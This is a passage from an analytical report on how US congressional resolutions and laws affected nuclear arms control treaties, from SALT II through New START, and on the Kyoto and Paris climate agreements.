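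The United States had already sought equality in August 1970, when its delegation proposed a common ceiling of 1,900 missiles and bombers. It gave this up after the Soviet side insisted on counting American aircraft based in Europe. But the amendment made it harder to give up equality a second time. When the second round of SALT began in November 1972, equal numbers of delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) were among the principal American objectives, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations from the White House, was less attached to equal numbers and explored a trade in which the Soviet Union would keep more launchers and the United States would have more missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union was about to deploy such missiles in large numbers, so a lower Soviet limit on them could have been worth more than an equal total.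 Jackson and the Defense Department resisted such trades.

Jackson also influenced who did the negotiating, so he did not have to rely only on the wording of a resolution. Early in 1973 the White House replaced much of the leadership of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had drafted the limited test ban, and many accounts attribute the purge to his pressure.

The Vladivostok ceilings met Jackson's condition by allowing each country the same total of 2,400 missiles and bombers. Brezhnev stopped asking to count American aircraft in Europe, and Ford stopped trying to reduce the Soviet Union's very large missiles, a type that the United States did not have. An equal total was easier to defend in Washington than Kissinger's trade. The United States had fewer than 2,400 at the time, so the ceiling allowed it to build weapons it had no plans to build. Jackson complained that the ceiling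 was too high.

President Carter signed the SALT II treaty with Brezhnev in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, a ceiling that was to fall to 2,250. At signature the Soviet Union declared 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the lower ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to remove about 250 and the United States about 30. The treaty text, which the National Academies reproduces, begins from a principle of "equality and equal security", a phrase that suited both governments. Soviet negotiators had long used "equal security" to argue that the Soviet Union deserved compensation for American bases near its borders.

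Jackson opposed the treaty because it let the Soviet Union keep 308 of its largest missiles while the United States could have none, and because it did not count a Soviet bomber that he believed could reach American territory. His 1972 mandate had asked for American limits no lower than the Soviet Union's, and by most readings the treaty met it, but the mandate did not specify whether senators should compare launchers, warheads or the weight that missiles could carry.

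The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9–6 in November 1979. The treaty's chances of ratification collapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to postpone the debate. The Senate never voted on it. Both countries broadly kept to the limits anyway until President Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Historians disagree about whether the invasion prevented ratification or the treaty had already fallen short of the 67 votes it needed that autumn. If it had, Jackson's mandate improved the American position on paper but did not make the Senate more likely to accept the treaty.

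Congress also influenced the first SALT agreements less visibly, without needing a resolution. The administration conceded in its talking points of May 1972 that it could not have got its full planned missile defence system, Safeguard, through Congress. A president cannot get much in exchange for giving up a system that the other side knows Congress will not pay for.

### A law that stopped American tests

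Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, was another sponsor of the unsuccessful 1973 resolution on a comprehensive test ban. In 1992 he tried again with two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell of Maine, the majority leader. This time they put binding rules into a spending bill for energy and water projects. The rules were detailed:

- The United States could not test at all for nine months, until July 1993.
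- It could then carry out at most 15 tests by the end of September 1996, mainly to make warheads safer.
- After that it could not test again unless another country did.
- The president had to give Congress a plan for a comprehensive test ban by the same date.

The Senate adopted the first version by 68–26 in August. President George H. W. Bush objected to the testing provisions but signed the bill on 2 October. The bill also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and the presidential election was a month away. The United States had carried out its most recent test nine days before he signed.

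Before this mandate, Bush clearly wanted to continue testing, and the law stopped him for the rest of his term. Bill Clinton, who took office in January 1993, could have used the 15 tests the law allowed from that July, but he extended the moratorium and never used any. From then on, the president's policy matched the law's aim, so their effects are difficult to separate.

Multilateral talks on a test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests in 1991 and France in 1992, and countries without nuclear weapons wanted a test ban in return for making the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. In May 1995 the treaty's members agreed to make it permanent and called for a test ban no later than 1996, which added a second deadline to the American one. Supporters of the 1992 law tend to credit it with making an American offer believable. Others give more credit to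 the end of the Cold War and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the law's deadline for ending American tests.

A law of this kind is almost the opposite of the tied hands Schelling described. His buyer made it costly for himself to concede, whereas Congress gave up testing before the talks began and kept only the right to resume if another country tested after 1996. Critics could fairly say that the United States had stopped testing without obtaining anything in return. But at least where American behaviour was concerned, other governments were not being asked to match a promise that a hostile Congress might later refuse to honour.

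They did have reason to doubt that the Senate would approve a treaty. It rejected this one on 13 October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that approval required 67 votes. Opponents doubted that other countries' small tests could be detected, and they did not trust the laboratories to keep old warheads reliable by computer simulation alone. Clinton had tried to reassure them in 1995 with safeguards similar to Kennedy's, including money for the laboratories. The scheduling of the vote also hurt the treaty's chances. Democrats had demanded a vote for months, but the Republican leadership then scheduled it at short notice, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay.

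The 1992 vote was a poor predictor of the treaty vote. Its 68 votes would have been enough to approve a treaty, but seven years and four elections had passed, and Republicans had taken control of the Senate. And senators who were willing to pause testing, with a way out if others tested, did not necessarily want a permanent international obligation. The law may even have made it easier to vote no, as Putnam's argument would suggest, because the United States had already stopped testing and would not resume just because the treaty failed.

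By its plain wording, the law's ban on testing lapsed in May 1998, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. After that, the moratorium depended on presidential policy. In October 2025, without asking Congress to change the law, President Trump announced that he had ordered testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries. His energy secretary then said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

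### Missile defence, modernisation and New START

The 1991 START treaty, which had cut US and Russian strategic forces, was due to expire in December 2009. President Obama opened talks with Russia on a replacement in spring 2009. While the talks continued, Congress passed the defence law for fiscal 2010, and Obama signed it in October.

Section 1251 of that law included a non-binding sense of Congress that the president should maintain the stated American position that the new treaty would not limit missile defences, space capabilities or advanced conventional weapons. It also required the president to send Congress a plan, with a ten-year budget, to modernise the nuclear weapons complex and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry the warheads. The plan was due when he sent the treaty to the Senate.

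The phrase "stated position" suggests that the mandate had little influence over the terms. Obama's negotiators had already told Russia that missile defence was not negotiable, and Congress told them to maintain that position. The mandate may still have helped them, because Russian negotiators pressed hard on the subject and the Americans could point to the law. In December 2009, all 40 Republican senators and the independent Joseph Lieberman, more than enough to block a treaty, also wrote to Obama to insist on modernisation.

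New START, signed in Prague on 8 April 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It respected the protected subjects almost completely. The preamble recognises a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons. Article V bars both countries from converting missile launchers to hold defensive interceptors, which the United States had no plans to do. Strategic missiles with conventional warheads also count towards the limits. Russia said in a unilateral statement that it might withdraw if American missile defences grew too much.

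Some Republicans treated the preamble as a breach. John McCain proposed an amendment to remove its sentence on missile defence, which the Senate rejected by 37–59 in December 2010. Any change to the text would have sent the treaty back to Russia. Senators instead stated in their resolution of approval that the treaty placed no limits on missile defence beyond Article V, and Obama wrote to the Senate's leaders promising to continue the American missile defence programme.

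The budget plan mattered more to the vote. In May 2010 the administration promised about $80 billion over ten years for the warhead complex, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In November, after months of talks with Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, it raised the warhead figure to about $85 billion. Kyl still voted against the treaty, but 13 other Republicans voted for it on 22 December, and the Senate approved it 71–26. With 97 senators voting, approval required 65 votes, so the 58 Democrats and allied independents needed at least seven Republicans.

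Accounts differ on how much of the money was offered to win those votes. On one view, Republicans received credit for a policy that was coming anyway. The administration had asked for an increase of about a tenth for the warhead complex in February 2010, two months before the signing, and its defence secretary, Robert Gates, had argued for modernisation since the previous administration. The extra money in November is harder to explain without the treaty, because nothing else had changed in the six months since the first plan. The Senate also required the president to report to Congress if later budgets fell short of the plan. They fell short almost at once, after Congress itself capped spending in 2011, but the treaty stayed in force.

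### Four mandates compared

| Mandate | What Congress or its members asked for | The executive's position beforehand | Vote on the resulting treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd–Humphrey resolution, 1963 | A ban on tests in the air and at sea | Had offered the same ban in 1962 | 80–19 |
| Jackson amendment, 1972 | Limits no lower than the Soviet Union's | Had sought equality in 1970, then accepted unequal limits | None (SALT II) |
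| Testing law, 1992 | An end to American tests by 1996 | Opposed | 48–51 |
| Section 1251, 2009 | No limits on missile defence; a modernisation plan | Already excluded missile defence from the talks | 71–26 |

The Senate approved the two treaties that followed mandates whose demands the president already shared. It did not approve the treaties that followed the mandates of 1972 and 1992, when Congress did the most to change the executive's position. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the two failures have separate explanations in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the politics of 1999. But a plausible reason for the pattern is that a president who agrees with Congress can use the negotiations to build a majority. A president who was pushed into a position, or inherited it from a law, may secure the terms Congress demanded but lack the votes for approval.

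A statement of support for a goal, such as Dodd and Humphrey's, is the easiest to write and the least likely to cause harm. It can reduce the political risk of an offer that the president is already inclined to make, and it gives sceptics a chance to say publicly what they would accept. It does little when the president is not interested, as the 1973 resolution shows.

Jackson's symmetry condition, which required the other side to accept the same limits, is the most likely of the four mandates to have changed the terms of a negotiation. It lasted through three presidencies, partly because equality is easy to explain. Its benefits are less certain. Kissinger's trade might have restricted the Soviet missiles that Jackson feared most, so demanding equal totals may have led to a worse treaty by Jackson's own standards. Nobody knows whether the Soviet government would have accepted that trade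 on good terms, so the argument is unlikely to be settled.

The 1992 law is the only one of the four that forced a president to do something he opposed. It could bind the American government without committing later senators to approve a treaty. Because the law needed only a simple majority, a lower threshold than treaty approval, passing such a law may overstate support for an agreement.

Section 1251 combined a protected subject with a side payment, a benefit outside the treaty that makes it easier to vote for. Because the subject was protected, an argument that might have defeated the treaty took up only a sentence in the preamble and one minor article. The side payment let senators who disliked arms control support the treaty without seeming to weaken the country's defences.

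Concessions of this kind are older than the term suggests. Kennedy promised to continue underground testing, the 1972 law came with a commitment to weapons research, and Clinton offered money for the laboratories. Congress has seldom accepted a limit on nuclear weapons without also supporting the weapons that remain. Critics of arms control as a whole regard this as proof that the treaties merely redirect the competition, as *The New York Review of Books* argued about underground testing. Senate supporters of arms control usually answered that there would have been no treaties without these promises. That answer is hard to dismiss for 1963 and 2010, given how much effort both administrations put into the promises.

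### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text permitted a single extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, ending inspections and the exchange of data, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, and President Trump called it a good idea. Such an understanding would have been a political commitment without inspections. No successor treaty was in place when New START ended, so neither country had a binding limit on its strategic nuclear forces. When START expired in December 2009, by contrast, a 2002 treaty still limited deployed warheads, and the two governments were close to finishing a replacement.

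The Limited Test Ban Treaty, the oldest of these agreements, has lasted longest. It has no end date and is still in force, and a country that wants to leave must give three months' notice. To design an exit for a limit on AI development, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier agreements end, including START and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. None of them listed conditions that would show the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly covered what happens when a country wants to leave early. A fixed term is simple to verify, but Finke warns that parties who expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing for the end. None of the four American mandates covered what should happen when a treaty expired.

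Some senators have returned to the approach of 1963. Edward Markey's S. Res. 61 expresses support for arms control and for negotiated limits on both Russian and Chinese strategic forces, and the Congressional Record (2025) shows that he was still adding a sponsor that September. Including China makes a symmetry condition much harder to write. China has never accepted a limit on its nuclear forces, and the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at just over 600 warheads in 2024, well under half of what New START let the United States deploy. An equal ceiling at the American level would let China more than double its arsenal, and one at the Chinese level would require the United States to give up most of its deployed warheads.

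## The Byrd–Hagel resolution and the Kyoto Protocol, 1997 to 2001

China was also the hardest part of meeting the symmetry condition that the Senate set for a climate treaty in July 1997. Senators wanted developing countries such as China to accept limits on their emissions, but the governments negotiating the treaty, including the American one, had agreed two years earlier that it would contain no new commitments for those countries.

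The parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change agreed the Berlin Mandate at their first conference, held in Berlin in April 1995. The 1992 convention had set industrialised countries a voluntary aim of returning their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but most of them were going to miss it. Delegates from 117 member countries spent "seemingly endless hours" on whether these commitments were adequate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 March* (1995). Despite its name, the mandate was an agreement between governments, not an instruction from a legislature. It opened talks on stronger commitments for industrialised countries after 2000, to finish in 1997. India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future* (1996) lists its main elements, including an exemption for developing countries and a decision to consider the small island states'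 proposal for a 20 percent cut by 2005.

The exemption followed from the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. Under this principle, industrialised countries would cut emissions first because they had produced most of the greenhouse gases already in the atmosphere and could better afford the cuts.

Members of Congress objected to the exemption from the start. *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Sprinz and Bang, 2010) describes a House hearing in March 1995, just before the Berlin conference, at which legislators asked for reassurance that the United States would not sign a treaty that left out any major emitter. The Clinton administration accepted the Berlin Mandate anyway, and many senators felt that it had ignored them. The administration went further in July 1996, when Timothy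 Wirth, the State Department official in charge of the talks, announced that the United States now wanted the new targets to be legally binding.

*Global Climate Change* (Morrissey 1996), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the dispute nine months before the Senate vote. Many in Congress thought the Berlin Mandate was flawed because it continued to treat developed and developing countries differently, and they feared a loss of competitiveness. American negotiators insisted that the United States would probably support only goals that required all countries to participate. The State Department planned to reconcile this position with the Berlin Mandate by waiting until after Kyoto to bring up limits for developing countries.

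### What the Senate asked for

Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, introduced the resolution on 12 June 1997, according to the legislative history kept by ProPublica. His main partner was Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican in his first year in the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it without changes. By the day of the vote it had 65 sponsors, almost twice the number needed to block a treaty.

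The text the U.S. Senate adopted sets two conditions for signing an agreement and makes one request about paperwork. The developing-country condition is that the United States should not sign any agreement that imposes new limits on industrialised countries unless it also imposes "new specific scheduled commitments" on developing countries "within the same compliance period". A compliance period is the span of years over which a country's emissions count towards its target.

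The words "specific" and "scheduled" ruled out the State Department's plan, because it promised only further talks. Other parts of the condition were looser. Developing countries could "limit or reduce" their emissions, so a country could meet the condition by slowing the growth of its emissions. The Senate did not say how large the commitments had to be, or whether all 129 developing countries had to make them or only large ones such as the five named in the preamble (China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea).

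The economic condition was that the agreement must not cause "serious harm to the economy of the United States". The resolution joined its two conditions with "or", so an agreement that broke either one did not meet the Senate's terms. The Senate did not define serious harm or say who would judge it. Estimates of the cost varied widely. In 1998 the White House's economic advisers expected a permit to emit one ton of carbon to cost $14 to $23, assuming extensive international trading. The Energy Department's statistical agency, using other assumptions, estimated $67 to $348.

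The Senate asked the president to send, with any agreement that needed its approval, a detailed account of the laws and regulations required to carry it out and an analysis of the costs. The request reflected a recent grievance over an economic model of the treaty, which the administration had promised Congress for more than a year. Shortly before the vote, the administration's chief economist, Janet Yellen, told a House committee that the effort had failed. These two documents were the only things the Senate asked for that the administration could deliver without another country's consent.

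Both conditions covered agreements reached in Kyoto "or thereafter", so they had no end date.

The argument for the developing-country condition was partly environmental. Senators expected China to become the largest emitter by 2015, and a draft study for the Energy Department had found that limits on six heavy industries in participating countries would mostly move output, jobs and emissions elsewhere. Limiting emissions only in industrialised countries could therefore eliminate American jobs without reducing global emissions much. The main argument against the condition was about fairness. Patty Murray of Washington state, who voted for the resolution, acknowledged in the debate that industrialised countries had emitted far more per person, and she wanted them to help developing countries with technology and money.

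### Why 95 senators could agree

The Senate debated the resolution for two hours on a Friday morning. In speeches recorded in the Congressional Record, its supporters disagreed about whether there should be a treaty at all and about what the developing-country condition meant.

| Senator | View of a climate treaty | Reading of the developing-country condition |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Byrd, Democrat | For, if all large emitters took part | Binding commitments from the outset, suited to each country's level of development |
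| John Kerry, Democrat | For | A good-faith schedule, with extra years for countries that needed them |
| Joseph Lieberman, Democrat | For | Numerical limits before the compliance period ended |
| Chuck Hagel, Republican | Doubted that one was needed | Legally binding limits for developing countries |
| Trent Lott, Republican | Against the treaty under negotiation | The same rules at the same time |
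| Jon Kyl, Republican | Against binding limits | Unclear, and too weak if only the timetable had to match |

Hagel said that the science was inconclusive and that the treaty then under negotiation could not meet either condition. Byrd believed that human activity was probably changing the climate and that governments should act at once. He told the Senate, "I am not out to kill the treaty," but added that he would help to kill it if it exempted developing countries.

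In the debate, Byrd explained the condition in more detail than the resolution's text contains. Jeff Bingaman of New Mexico had not sponsored the resolution, because he feared that it required identical commitments from rich and poor countries. In a prepared exchange, Byrd told him that it did not, and that each country should make "unique and binding commitments" that matched its level of industrialisation, with all countries starting at the same time. Byrd also said that the first steps could be "relatively modest" and that the period could be five, seven or ten years, but he would not accept a promise to return to the subject later.

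Kerry stretched the wording further. He thought that a developing country could take two, three, five or more years longer to reach a goal and still be within the same compliance period. Lieberman argued that negotiators could satisfy the resolution even under the Berlin Mandate. That was a generous reading, since the preamble criticises the mandate for exempting developing countries. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, by contrast, spoke of the same emission levels and timetables for every country. Kyl, who would later bargain over New START, noticed that his colleagues were reading the same words in opposite ways. He warned that a treaty could give China the same deadline as the United States but a target so lax that China would have to do nothing.

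Senators also disagreed about emissions trading, which the resolution does not mention. Under emissions trading, a country or company that cuts its emissions more than it has to can sell the surplus to another. Kerry considered it essential for American competitiveness, particularly because European countries planned to divide their target among themselves. Byrd thought negotiators might explore it, and Hagel opposed it in any form.

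The Clinton administration did not resist the resolution either. Max Baucus of Montana reported that Wirth had called it "largely on the button" at a recent hearing. Senators close to the administration could therefore support the popular position that China should do its share without opposing the president.

The vote reliably shows that the Senate would not accept a treaty without any commitments from developing countries, but it is a much poorer guide to what the Senate would have accepted. A modest but binding target for China would have satisfied Byrd but probably not Lott, and it might have divided the 95 senators who voted for the resolution in almost any proportion. A foreign government that wanted to meet the Senate's terms could not have learned from the text how large the commitments had to be.

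### From Kyoto to the signature

In October 1997 President Clinton proposed that the United States bring its emissions back to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. He said the country would not accept binding obligations unless key developing countries participated "meaningfully". The earlier plan had been to leave developing countries until later, and the Senate vote is the most obvious reason for the change. But "meaningful participation" was much vaguer than the Senate's "specific scheduled commitments", so the president could decide for himself what was enough.

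In Kyoto that December, the American delegation held to its target of keeping emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore arrived and told it to show more flexibility. The United States then accepted a 7 percent cut from that level. The European Union, which had proposed a 15 percent cut for industrialised countries, accepted 8 percent for itself. Senators had been told to expect American emissions to be 10 to 13 percent above their 1990 level by 2000, so meeting the American target would require a cut of more than 7 percent from the expected level.

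The Kyoto Protocol set no new limits for developing countries. A draft article would have let them volunteer for one, but China, India and others objected, and the chairman removed it on the last night. The Protocol therefore did not meet the resolution's condition on developing countries under any interpretation senators had offered in July.

The United States did better on subjects that the resolution did not cover. The protocol allowed industrialised countries to trade emissions, earn credits through the Clean Development Mechanism by paying for cuts in developing countries, and count some of the carbon that forests absorb. The Europeans had been wary of these provisions. A German participant told Hovi and colleagues that the American delegation knew how much others wanted the United States in the agreement and used the resolution to press for flexibility on these points. If so, the Senate's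 opposition won concessions other than those the Senate had asked for.

After Kyoto, the administration tried to get commitments from developing countries one at a time. It proposed voluntary targets that would rise or fall with economic growth, but China did not agree. In November 1998, at a conference in Buenos Aires, President Menem announced that Argentina would accept a binding target. The United States signed the protocol within 24 hours. American advisers then helped Argentina design a target for its emissions relative to the size of its economy. Argentina produced only about 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and no large developing country followed its example.

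The signature directly contradicted the resolution, which concerned signing, but had no legal consequences. Clinton announced that he would not submit the protocol to the Senate until key developing countries took part, and he never did. The protocol's opponents wanted a vote more than its supporters did. In January 1998 Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told Clinton that the committee would not consider the nuclear test ban treaty until it had dealt with the Kyoto Protocol and with changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

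Congress also used its control of spending. Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican, introduced a House version of the resolution in July 1997 with 102 cosponsors, but the House never voted on it. He had more success with spending bills. For fiscal years 1999 to 2001, Congress barred the use of certain funds, including the Environmental Protection Agency's, for regulations to carry out the protocol before the Senate had approved it. Unlike the resolution, these bans were binding on officials. The United States remained a signatory and could keep negotiating, but the administration could no longer start to meet the 7 percent target by regulation and present the Senate with a policy already under way.

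George W. Bush opposed the protocol in his 2000 campaign but promised to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. In March 2001, in a letter replying to Hagel, Helms and two other senators, he rejected the protocol and dropped the promise. Like the Senate, he objected that the protocol exempted most of the world and would seriously harm the American economy. He said the Senate's 95–0 vote showed "a clear consensus" that it was unfair and ineffective.

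### Did the resolution keep the United States out?

One reading, which Bush's letter seems to support, is that the resolution ended American participation. The Senate set two conditions, the protocol failed at least one of them, and two presidents in turn treated the vote as an obstacle or a justification. Another reading is that the resolution made public an opposition that already existed and exceeded the one-third of senators needed to block a treaty.

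The second reading is better supported. Republicans held 55 of the 100 Senate seats both in 1997 and after the 1998 election, so the protocol would have needed 22 Republican votes even with the support of every Democrat. Forty-five of the resolution's 65 sponsors were Republicans, and 34 votes are enough to block a treaty. Many of these Republicans objected to any binding limit. In 1993, a Senate controlled by Democrats had also refused to pass Clinton's proposed tax on the energy content of fuels, which would have raised energy prices, as limits on carbon would.

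Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, the United States would have needed a law to reduce its emissions, and opponents could have forced supporters to find 60 Senate votes for it. Senators from states that depended on coal, oil, manufacturing or farming had reasons to oppose such a law whatever China did.

People who worked on the issue at the time mostly say the opposition already existed. Hovi and colleagues interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans who had taken part in the climate negotiations or followed them closely. One American said the administration could perhaps have moved a few senators, but not enough, and that without commitments from key developing countries "we knew it was going to be shredded".

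The interviewers first asked why the United States had stayed out, and then read three explanations aloud:

- Other delegations wrongly thought that the Senate was bluffing.
- The Europeans preferred an ambitious agreement without the United States to a weak one with it.
- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate before Kyoto and wanted an agreement that would make it look climate-friendly.

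The explanation that the administration had given up received the most support, especially from Germans and Americans, but also the harshest criticism. The explanation that delegations had suspected a bluff came second and was the Norwegians' favourite. Only the Germans gave much support to the explanation based on European preferences, and even they ranked it last.

Participants gave these recollections in 2007 and 2008, when everyone knew that the United States had stayed out. The interviews record what participants believed about each other, and nobody from a developing country was interviewed. They also cannot separate the effect of the resolution from the effect of the opposition behind it, because all three explanations depend on that opposition being real.

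If the administration had indeed given up, however, the resolution may have made it easier for Gore to concede a 7 percent cut, which its sponsors did not intend. The Berlin Mandate had made the developing-country condition almost impossible to meet. Once the administration expected to fail that condition, a target of no change was hardly more likely to win Senate approval than a 7 percent cut. One German said that after Gore's intervention the Europeans concluded that they "could strike a deal on their own terms". If the Senate had set a condition that could be met, the American delegation might have had a reason to keep holding out.

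Several interviewees rejected this account as cynical. They pointed out that Clinton and Gore cared about climate change and that their administration kept looking for terms the Senate might accept, in Argentina and then at The Hague in 2000. Clinton also set up a White House task force to build support among businesses and the public. And if the aim had been to blame Republicans, the obvious move would have been to submit the protocol and let them defeat it. But the argument about incentives holds even if the administration was sincere, because a negotiator who wanted a strong treaty would also have had little reason to pursue a Senate majority that was already out of reach.

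The resolution made the American refusal easier and more lasting, though it probably did not cause the refusal, since the protocol would have fallen short of 67 Senate votes anyway. Kerry, Lieberman and other supporters of a treaty had voted for a condition that the protocol did not meet, so they would have had to explain a change of mind if they backed it. Bush could present a decision that suited his own party as the view of the whole Senate.

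### Why other governments did not meet the terms

The Senate's recorded, unanimous vote five months before the final talks appeared to give the United States the advantage that Schelling described. Putnam's theory implies that negotiators consider only agreements that every country's legislature can be expected to approve. Hovi and colleagues call Kyoto a deviant case for that theory. In 2004, the former head of the UN climate secretariat still found the outcome "something of a mystery".

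Part of the explanation is that the governments most willing to make concessions could not provide what the Senate wanted. Schelling's seller could meet the buyer's limit by lowering the price. Here the Europeans wanted the United States in the agreement, but China, India and other developing countries would have had to make the commitments the Senate required. Those countries could refuse by pointing to the Berlin Mandate, in which the United States had already agreed to exempt them. One German recalled that other countries regarded the attempt to bring them in through the resolution as "wishful thinking".

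The Europeans also misjudged the Senate. Several interviewees said that delegations knew little about how the United States approves treaties and thought a determined president could push one through. In many European countries the government has a majority in parliament, so a parliamentary resolution seldom stops it. One German described the reaction as "just another resolution", and another could not tell whether American hints about ratification were real or "part of a poker game". A Norwegian remembered suspicions that the Americans were "hiding behind the Senate". A recorded vote should have removed these doubts, but only people who know what it takes to approve a treaty can understand what such a vote means.

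Other interviewees doubted that anyone had been so naive. A Norwegian thought it was clear at the time that the agreement would have trouble in the Senate, and an American said that anyone who took a unanimous vote for a bluff did not understand the system. Both accounts may be accurate, because the delegations were large and some participants recalled that negotiators focused on their own technical subjects and had little time to think about ratification in other countries. Although the 1997 vote had implied that the United States would not ratify the protocol, some governments were surprised when Bush publicly opposed it in March 2001.

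The American side did not use the threat consistently. Byrd said in 2003 that the resolution was meant "to strengthen the hand of the administration", but a resolution can do that only if the administration wants the same thing as the legislature and is prepared to walk away. An American interviewee said that relations between Congress and the White House were too poor for them to coordinate such a strategy. The administration had also accepted the Berlin Mandate, and Gore's arrival showed other delegations that the United States would make a deal without the developing countries.

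European ministers were also constrained, because voters and environmental groups at home expected ambitious targets. A German participant said his delegation would have been "in big trouble" if it had returned with something much weaker. The Europeans were still willing to concede a lot. Several interviewees insisted that hardly anyone in Kyoto wanted an agreement without the United States, and cited the concessions on emissions trading as evidence.

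The protocol could enter into force without the United States. It required ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 percent, so it could not block the protocol by itself, but its absence made Russia's ratification essential. When Bush withdrew, the European Union surprised many observers by working to save the agreement. *The Persistence of the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi, Skodvin and Andresen, 2003) weighs four explanations for why other industrialised countries continued. Russia ratified in 2004, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005.

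The protocol did not limit China's carbon dioxide emissions, which overtook those of the United States in about 2006, nine years earlier than the senators had expected. The Senate had been right about how large this gap in the agreement would be, but its demand had not closed it. In Byrd's own version of the condition, every country would commit at the same time, at a level suited to its development. That was closer to the Paris Agreement of 2015 than to anything governments were prepared to discuss in Kyoto.

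## Agreements made without a Senate vote, and Congress's replies, 2001 to 2026

In 2011 governments decided to negotiate a climate agreement covering every country. The Obama administration had little hope that the Senate would approve it. A bill to cap American emissions had passed the House in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate, although Democrats held almost 60 seats there. Republicans won control of the Senate in 2014. The administration therefore sought an agreement that the president could join on his own authority, as Werksman recounts in the *Maryland Journal of International Law*.

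### A climate agreement designed around the Senate

Under the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted on 12 December 2015, each country chooses its own emissions target. It has to submit the target, submit a new one every five years, and report on its emissions and progress. These procedures are legally binding, but meeting the target is not. The United States would not have breached the agreement by missing President Obama's target, which was to bring American emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025.

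Bodansky (2016) explains that a legally binding agreement can contain provisions that create no legal obligation, and that whether a provision creates one depends largely on whether it uses "shall" or "should". On the last afternoon of the Paris climate talks, the American delegation found an unexpected "shall" in Article 4.4 of the final draft that would have required developed countries to adopt economy-wide emissions targets. Secretary of State John Kerry insisted on going back to "should", and an official read out the change among a list of technical corrections. Treating it as a correction made other countries less likely to ask for changes of their own.

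The word mattered because in October the State Department had assured Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, that it was not seeking legally binding targets. If the "shall" had stayed, senators could have argued that the United States was taking on a new obligation that needed their consent.

There were other reasons for this design besides the Senate. China and India also refused to let other governments set their targets, and many countries had already made national pledges after the Copenhagen conference of 2009. The European Union preferred binding targets but conceded. The prospect of a Senate refusal probably influenced other governments more than it had in Kyoto, because the United States was now asking for weaker obligations, which they could accept without taking on anything new themselves. But the constraint did not get Obama a better agreement by his own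 standards, since he wanted stronger climate policy than the Senate did.

### Whether the president could join alone

Supporters of joining the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote relied mainly on the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. They argued that the Paris procedures merely carried out that convention. They also argued that the president was not promising anything that required a new law, because existing laws such as the Clean Air Act already allowed the government to limit emissions. Before the Paris conference, Wirth (2015) went further, arguing that even binding targets would not necessarily need the Senate's consent or new legislation, and that Obama's existing climate plan could supply enough legal authority for all or part of the agreement, depending on its form.

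Opponents cited the same convention. In 1992 the Foreign Relations Committee had recorded its understanding that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come to the Senate, and the first Bush administration had accepted this. Before the Paris conference, Grossman, a lawyer and adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, testified that domestic law limited what the president could promise there. Groves (2016), a fellow at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a House committee in *Paris Climate Promise* that months before the conference, the White House had made clear that it planned to bypass the Senate.

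Supporters replied that the 1992 understanding covered only binding targets. The American delegation had cared so much about one verb because it made the final text fit that reading, but no court settled the question.

Congress never voted on the agreement. Members introduced resolutions to oppose it or to set conditions for joining, but none advanced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2016). In late 2015 both houses voted to cancel Obama's emissions rules for power plants, which his target partly depended on. He vetoed those resolutions, and their supporters lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The Supreme Court suspended the main rule in February 2016. Obama had also pledged $3 billion to a UN climate fund but had paid only $1 billion when he left office. A president may be able to join an agreement without Congress but usually needs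 laws and money to carry it out.

### Joining and leaving the Paris Agreement

The United States joined the agreement under Obama and has since left it twice. Congress did not vote on any of these decisions.

| President | Decision | Date it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | Join | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Leave | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Rejoin | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Leave | 27 January 2026 |

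The Paris Agreement's exit clause did more to keep the United States in the agreement than any American procedure. A country could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement took effect, and it then had to wait another year. So although President Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, the United States remained a member for almost all of his first term. By 2025 only the one-year wait applied.

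In January 2026 Trump also ordered the country's withdrawal from the 1992 convention. The Senate had approved the convention, but presidents have long left treaties without asking the Senate. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin based on the 1992 vote. If not, the convention would be harder to rejoin than an executive agreement, which a new president can rejoin on the first day in office.

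### The letter to Iran and the review law

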